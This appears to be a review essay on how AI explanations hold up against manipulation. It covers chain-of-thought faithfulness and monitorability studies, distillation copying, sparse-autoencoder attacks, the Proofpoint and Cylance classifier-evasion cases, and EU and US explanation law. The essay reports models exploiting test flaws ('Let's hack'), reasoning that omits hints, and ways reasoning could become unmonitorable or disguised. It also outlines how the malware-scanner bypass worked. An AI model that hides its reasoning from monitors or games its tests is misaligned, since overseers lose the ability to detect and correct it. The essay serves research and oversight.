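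*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that replaces the model's reasoning with meaningless filler, in this case three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text, and the chain passes. In many of Zaman and Srivastava's settings, more than 20 per cent of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60 per cent did. Lanham's team also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and paraphrased it. They found that models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

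These tests show that the text affected the answer, but not that it gave the true reasons. Suppose a model accepts the professor's answer and then writes a false argument for it. The argument may push the model further towards that answer, so deleting it could change the model's final answer. The text would then pass the test even though it conceals the professor's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. After 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had produced at least one chain that mentioned the professor in nearly 90 per cent of cases. They take this as a sign that a single chain omits the hint for lack of room. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of independent attempts would reach about the same rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A customer who received a single explanation from such a model would usually get one that omitted the hint. Extra attempts made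 little difference when the hint was in hidden data or marked with black squares.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it includes every critical cause, so one that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as separate from faithfulness. Under either definition, the omission matters to someone contesting a decision, such as the applicant whose lender never mentioned that it penalised their postcode.

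### Reasoning text as evidence of misbehaviour

Developers also read reasoning text to check whether a model is misbehaving, and the text can be useful for this even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for this practice. About forty researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes signed the paper. It cites models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

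Their strongest argument is that transformers, the usual design for language models, have to write down intermediate results when a task needs enough sequential steps. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers and can't return from a later layer to an earlier one. To feed a late result back in, the model has to write a token, which it then reads from the first layer again. If a task needs 300 steps that each depend on the one before, and the model can do 100 per token, it has to write down at least two intermediate results. People can usually read these, because the model learned to write from human text.

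Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from a mere tendency to do so, which is less dependable. Hint experiments mostly measure the tendency, since a model can copy a professor's answer in very few steps. Many everyday decisions also take few steps. A language model can mark down applicants from certain postcodes without a long calculation, so the argument from necessity gives a refused applicant little protection. The argument is more relevant to a complicated cyberattack, which a model would probably have to plan in writing.

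METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It compares a model's chain of thought to a scratchpad, which may contain enough to monitor the model even though it isn't a full account of the model's reasoning.

According to Korbak and colleagues, reasoning text stays useful only under certain conditions:

- Developers should be cautious about rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, since a model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good.
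- Rewards for the final answer can have the same effect indirectly, because the same parameters produce both texts.
- Very long training on results alone may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
- A new design that reasons internally, without writing tokens, would remove the need to think out loud.

The paper also gives several objections to its own case. Harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety if the model can do the harmful reasoning internally. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and future models may learn to disguise their reasoning. A strict rule against training the reasoning could stop developers from correcting it in ways that make models safer.

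### What has happened to monitorability

OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that training at the scale of the time didn't appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but concludes that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the reasoning text.

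One of OpenAI's precautions is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

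The design of Astra caused a separate dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers several times before writing a token. In the example above, a model that looped three times could do all 300 steps without writing anything. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and wrote that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability, according to TNW (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues the year before.

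A standard would need agreed measurements. OpenAI has published test data and code for measuring monitorability and added results for several older models to their safety documents. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that are easier to run: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Neither can replace the hint experiment, because a false argument could score well on both.

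### Why reasoning text helps a copier

A company can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. Developers routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can distill them too, much as attackers copy classifiers by querying them.

Reasoning text makes each query more valuable to someone copying a model. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but in Young's experiment the reasoning before it had a median length of 827 tokens for MiniMax-M2.5 and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. The copier can train a new model to predict all of those tokens, and so to imitate the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

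In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A per-account limit low enough to prevent this would also inconvenience many honest customers.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and they don't show how much the copied models improved. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that people have long disagreed about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

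Only part of the alleged copying targeted reasoning text. A secondary account, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek's attempt to collect reasoning data. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax's attempt to copy Claude's ability to write code and coordinate tools. Hiding the reasoning would have done little to stop MiniMax, because a copier can learn from finished code and recorded actions. A copier can also ask a model to show its working in the answer, although that working may differ from the hidden reasoning.

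### What users lose when the reasoning is hidden

Developers who want to make copying harder can withhold the reasoning or show a summary of it. Korbak and colleagues also warn that if the public can read the reasoning, a company may come under pressure to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe or avoids embarrassment, which would make it less useful to monitors. But they note that public access would also let users find and report problems, so they make no recommendation either way.

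Young's results suggest that users who see only a model's final answers can miss a lot of the information in its reasoning. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93 and 0 per cent. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and rarely discuss how the model reached them. In either case, a user who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would not have learned about the hints.

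A summary of an explanation restores some of the information, but it can leave out the most important sentence, and it repeats any false reasons in the original. Readers can't check the summary without the original, so a dishonest company could use it to mislead them, as it could with a surrogate model that makes the system look better than it is.

A company could let auditors read a model's full reasoning under a duty of confidentiality while customers receive summaries. The auditors could then compare the two, and competitors would get less text to train on. This is close to the role-based access that Allana and colleagues recommend for other explanations. But the auditors would still have to check that the company gave them the reasoning its model wrote. Even that text might leave out the real cause of the model's answer.

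### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can check a written explanation against the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The activations showed that the model combined a kind of lookup table for similar sums with features that performed addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This is evidence against relying on explanations given after the answer, but weaker evidence about a chain of thought, which the model writes before the answer and can use to reach it.

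Activations are hard to read because most single numbers in them have no clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* translates them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If h is the list of activations, the translation is

z = φ(Wh + b)

where training sets W and b, and φ turns most entries into zeros. Training also requires that a second formula can approximately rebuild h from z. Researchers label each entry of z with a concept, usually by finding out what the texts that activate it have in common. An auditor could then read off, for example, that a loan application had activated the concepts "debt" and "nationality".

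Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the active concepts stay active when one token changes. They used three open models (two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B) and short texts, most of them 5 to 30 tokens long. A search program with access to the model's internals looked for the replacement or added token that changed the concepts most. They measured the change by *concept overlap*, the share of the most active concepts that two texts have in common.

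In the main test, a single token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. When the aim was instead to imitate an unrelated text, the program could nearly double the overlap with that text. It could also switch individual concepts on or off in more than 60 per cent of attempts, and it succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts to switch one off. It consistently failed to switch on the least active concepts, perhaps because some entries never activate for any text.

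Li and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is at fault, not the language model. For each dataset, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects one property in the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This shows that one broad property survived, but the activations as a whole may still have changed considerably. They must have changed somewhat, because they are the autoencoder's only input.

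Li and colleagues also measure small changes in a way that can overstate the attack's success. They assume that texts which differ by one token have similar meanings, but adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Some of the new concepts may therefore have accurately described the altered text.

Their test with synonyms avoids most of this problem. They had a language model replace one word with a synonym, without trying to mislead the autoencoder, and the overlap with the original still fell to between 66 and 73 per cent. But none of these swaps switched on or off any of the individually tracked concepts, which were those with the highest or lowest activation. The concepts that appeared or disappeared were probably weak ones near the cut-off, much as pixels with nearly equal scores change rank in a saliency map. Reading only the strongest concepts therefore protects an auditor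 somewhat against ordinary rewording, but not against an attacker.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines inserting an autoencoder into the language model itself as a defense. Attacks designed for the unmodified model worked less well on the modified one, especially when the autoencoder allowed few active entries. This may help protect a model, but its concept labels can still be easy to manipulate.

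An auditor who knows what to look for might do better with a probe, since the probes kept working on texts that had scrambled the autoencoder's concepts. But those texts were not designed to attack the probes, and a probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A probe trained to detect harmful requests would not reveal that a lender's model was using postcodes.

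## Deployed services, standards and law

Researchers have also attacked commercial AI products. In two well-documented cases from 2019, they learned how a security product worked from its scores and, in one case, also from the model itself. Neither product showed them an explainer's output.

### Two products that exposed their scores

Proofpoint sells a filter that uses machine learning to pick out malicious emails. Until September 2019, the filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that travel with the message. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could collect these scores, use them to train a copy of the filter, study the copy to learn what earned a good score, and write malicious emails to match. The entry mentions no actual email that got through this way.

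The scores were predictions, so any explanations came from the attacker's own work on the copy. Proofpoint could have made copying harder by removing the scores from the headers, but declining to explain its verdicts would not have prevented the copying.

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Such ratings mainly measure a flaw's direct effect, here the disclosure of some of the filter's scores. They may understate an attack that does its damage later, when someone uses the copied filter to prepare emails.

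The other product was an antivirus program from Cylance, which BlackBerry owned. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the security firm Skylight Cyber, describes how the firm switched on the program's detailed log and found a score for every file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. The model came with the program, so the researchers could also examine it and score any file. They found that adding text from a harmless program to the end of a malicious file could reverse the verdict, and one hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

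The parties disagreed about how serious this was. Skylight Cyber called the method universal and reported success on nearly 90 per cent of 384 malicious files. BlackBerry (2019) replied that the method bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85 per cent and Cylance's own figure as 50 per cent, and notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

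BlackBerry added tampering checks to the part of the program that reads files, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw in July 2019, but Skylight Cyber wrote in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center also expected that attackers could still use the remaining features for similar tricks.

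Feature attributions might have helped Cylance's developers notice how much weight their model gave to ordinary text. Warnecke and colleagues used such attributions to find similar accidental clues in research detectors.

### Why so few recorded cases involve explanations

The non-profit MITRE keeps ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. An early list of its case studies, *Case Studies Page*, has eleven entries, including the Proofpoint and Cylance cases, a poisoned chatbot and attacks on face recognition. None of the titles refers to an explanation interface.

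This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If one in ten attacks on AI systems involved an explanation interface, a random sample of eleven would still contain none about 31 per cent of the time. The eleven cases were not a random sample, and a title can leave out how an attacker got their information. The collection has also grown, to 42 case studies in November 2025 according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI.

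The collection includes cases that were not crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, labels the case an "exercise". MITRE (2026) describes new ways for the community to propose case studies, so the collection's contents depend partly on what people choose to submit, and a company that forges its explanations is unlikely to submit its own case.

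In the early cases, attackers often didn't need explanations because they could get enough information from scores, labels or the model itself. That doesn't show that explanation services are safe, and Luo's team had attacked commercial ones in tests by 2022.

### NIST's separate headings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, lists "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as two of the characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST asks organisations to balance the characteristics according to how they use the system. It is now revising the framework.

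Because the framework puts security and explainability under separate headings, an organisation could easily overlook attacks that exploit the explanations themselves. A bank could test whether small changes to an application alter its model's decisions and file the results under security, then give every refused applicant a SHAP report and file that under explainability. It would have done something under both headings without checking whether anyone could forge the SHAP values or use them to copy the model. The framework doesn't forbid such a check, but the bank would have to think of it.

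Vassilev, a NIST researcher, goes further in a set of slides, stating that no organisation can maximise explainability and adversarial robustness at the same time. The experiments support this better for some attacks than for others. More detailed explanations tend to help someone copy a model, and XRand protected a malware detector by making its explanations less accurate. But Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training also stabilised GradCAM maps, so the same training can make both predictions and explanations more robust.

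NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. It sorts attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Recovering a customer's figures from the explanation she received fits under privacy, and planting a backdoor fits under poisoning even if it also changes the saliency map. An attack that alters an input to change only the explanation has no obvious place, because evasion ordinarily means changing the prediction.

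### European security agencies

*Transparency of AI Systems*, by Müller, Lazar and Heck, sets out the position of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It defines transparency broadly, as providing information about an AI system's whole life cycle and about its surroundings, such as its supplier. It warns that information about how a system works, or about its limits, can show attackers where to strike, and that a company can abuse the trust that transparency creates, for example by describing a safety-critical application as uncritical or by labelling an opaque system transparent.

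To counter false information, Müller and colleagues propose an official label with checkable criteria. For leaks, they recommend a "need-to-know" principle, disclosing only what each audience needs. The small lender, for example, might tell the refused applicant how much debt would have been acceptable and show the full formula only to an auditor. Developers of language models follow a similar logic when they hide reasoning text from customers. Müller and colleagues argue from general considerations and tested no attacks, so their paper shows the agency's view but not the size of either danger.

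In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), BSI considers post-hoc explanations useful for research and for improving models, but calls their secure and reliable use in official assessments and consumer protection questionable. The reasons include that explanation methods disagree with each other and that explanations are easy to manipulate, according to *BSI* (2025), a summary by the German industry association Silicon Saxony. The agency wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees that work out how to apply the EU's AI Act.

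BSI's criteria for testing AI systems still treat security and explainability separately. Its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* has one area for security and robustness and another for explainability. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), a set of tests for banks and insurers, also separates security and robustness from transparency. A description of the same title by the consultancy d-fine counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas. Tests in separate areas can still overlap, but an examiner who works through the areas one at a time may not attack the explanations.

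In *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recommended building explainable models and reducing the information a model gives out, among other security measures. A company can do both by showing explanations only to its developers, but a lender that must explain its decisions to customers has to decide how much to withhold.

Advice on how to decide is easier to find than conclusive tests. Pachl and colleagues, some of whom work for a German testing company, recommend that developers first establish who needs an explanation and why, then choose an explainer that provides only that. They also recommend attacking the explanations before the system is released, using published methods that fit the data and explainer. Finally, they suggest digital signatures, which let a recipient check that nobody has altered an explanation since the company signed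 it. Signatures would protect against an intruder who changes a report on its way to the customer, but not against a lender that signs a false explanation or an applicant who alters her input before the explainer runs.

An examiner also needs to know what counts as adequate transparency. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues (2025) compared standards, guidelines and the AI Act in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* and found no widely accepted definition.

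### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include systems that assess whether people qualify for credit. Article 13 requires a supplier to make its system transparent enough for the business using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The supplier's instructions must cover, among other things, how accurate, robust and secure the system was in tests and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. If a software company sold the small lender its model, Article 13 would entitle the lender, but not the applicant, to this information.

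Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the business using the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. Email filters and malware scanners are not among the listed uses, so the Act gives the author of a blocked program no right to learn which features caused the block.

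Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention explanations. If a system produces a saliency map along with its prediction, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the map is an output that the supplier must protect from outsiders. That argument is harder to make for a separate explainer that the lender runs itself. Neither the supplier nor the lender is an unauthorised third party to its own system, so Article 15 does not address a company that falsifies its own explanations, as in most of the fairwashing experiments.

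These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 15 but depends on the same high-risk classification. An applicant can't safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

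### Data protection and trade secrets

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person a right to an explanation when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. The company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or an account of every calculation step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

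This suggestion comes close to a counterfactual explanation. The small lender could comply by telling the refused applicant that it would have accepted her with a debt of 0.5. It would not have to give her the counterfactual closest in straight-line distance, which would reveal the whole boundary at once. But three refused customers who shared their figures and their debt-only answers could probably work out the lender's entire rule, because three points are usually enough to fix a flat boundary in three dimensions.

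The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. In security terms, the authority may be able to check the short answer the customer receives against the formula behind it, which the customer can't do.

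The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so the lender that hid its postcode penalty would be breaking the law. The Court did not specify how to measure faithfulness or detect such a lie. Data protection authorities can demand documents and enter a company's premises, so they can gather much more evidence than queries alone would provide. They would still have to confirm that the formula they received is the one used to make the decisions.

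The GDPR has no rule about the robustness of explanations, but its general security duties probably apply to them. A SHAP report about a named loan applicant is her personal data, so the lender has to protect it from theft and tampering, just as it protects her application.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before LIME or SHAP existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

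The notice can still reveal very little. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also lets the lender give a reason such as "length of employment" without explaining how or why that factor counted against her. An intruder could not calculate the applicant's figures from such a notice, and a competitor would need a great many notices to copy the model. The applicant also learns less than she would from a counterfactual, because the lender need not tell her how much any figure would have to change.

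The commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but it accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or just above the cut-off.

The two methods can give different main reasons for the same refusal. Suppose the small lender raises its cut-off to 1 and refuses an applicant with average income, average years in work and a debt of 0.25. Compared with the average for all applicants, she falls short only on debt, which lowers her score by 0.1 points, so the first method gives debt as the main reason. The second method compares her with people who score exactly 1. If the features are independent and normally distributed, those people get on average 0.5 points from income, 0.18 from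 years employed and 0.32 from low debt. She is 0.5 points short of them on income, 0.42 on debt and 0.18 on years employed, so this method gives income as the main reason. Both reasons are true, so a lender could choose the method that produces the less embarrassing notices.

In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender must give specific reasons for an adverse credit decision and can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse not to. A lender that relies on post-hoc explanations must also be able to check their accuracy, which the circular said may be impossible for less interpretable models. A circular is only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only Congress can change, so it applies whether or not the circular is in force.

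| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must disclose | Protection against manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | supplier to the business using the system | instructions, tested performance, help with interpreting output | supplier must report tested robustness and security |
| AI Act, Article 15 | no explanation to affected people | nothing to affected people | system must resist outsiders; explanations not named |
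| AI Act, Article 86 | business to the affected person | role of the system and main elements of the decision | no specific requirement |
| GDPR, Article 15 | company to the person whose data it used | procedure and principles actually applied | must be true; general duties to secure personal data |
| Regulation B | lender to the refused applicant | specific principal reasons | reasons must be accurate; no test for tampering |

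### Whether post-hoc explanations can meet these duties

Lawyers and computer scientists have questioned whether the usual explainers can meet these laws' requirements. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it often have opposing interests. A refused loan applicant, for example, wants grounds to contest the decision, which the lender would rather not supply. The lender can pick whichever explainer suits it, and the applicant has no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with.

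This objection is strongest for complicated models. The small lender's formula is short enough to read, so an authority that has it can recalculate the applicant's score and see whether debt counted against her. If the lender used a deep network instead, the authority could still recalculate the score but would have no equally direct way to check a list of reasons. It could rerun the network with a different debt figure, which would test a counterfactual well but would not settle whether debt or income was the principal reason.

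Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derived requirements for explainers from several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company directors. They concluded that these areas require different properties and that current explainers don't fully provide those properties, particularly correctness. A bank therefore can't assume that one SHAP report will satisfy an applicant's right of access, its directors' duty to understand the model, and a court deciding who is liable for a faulty decision.
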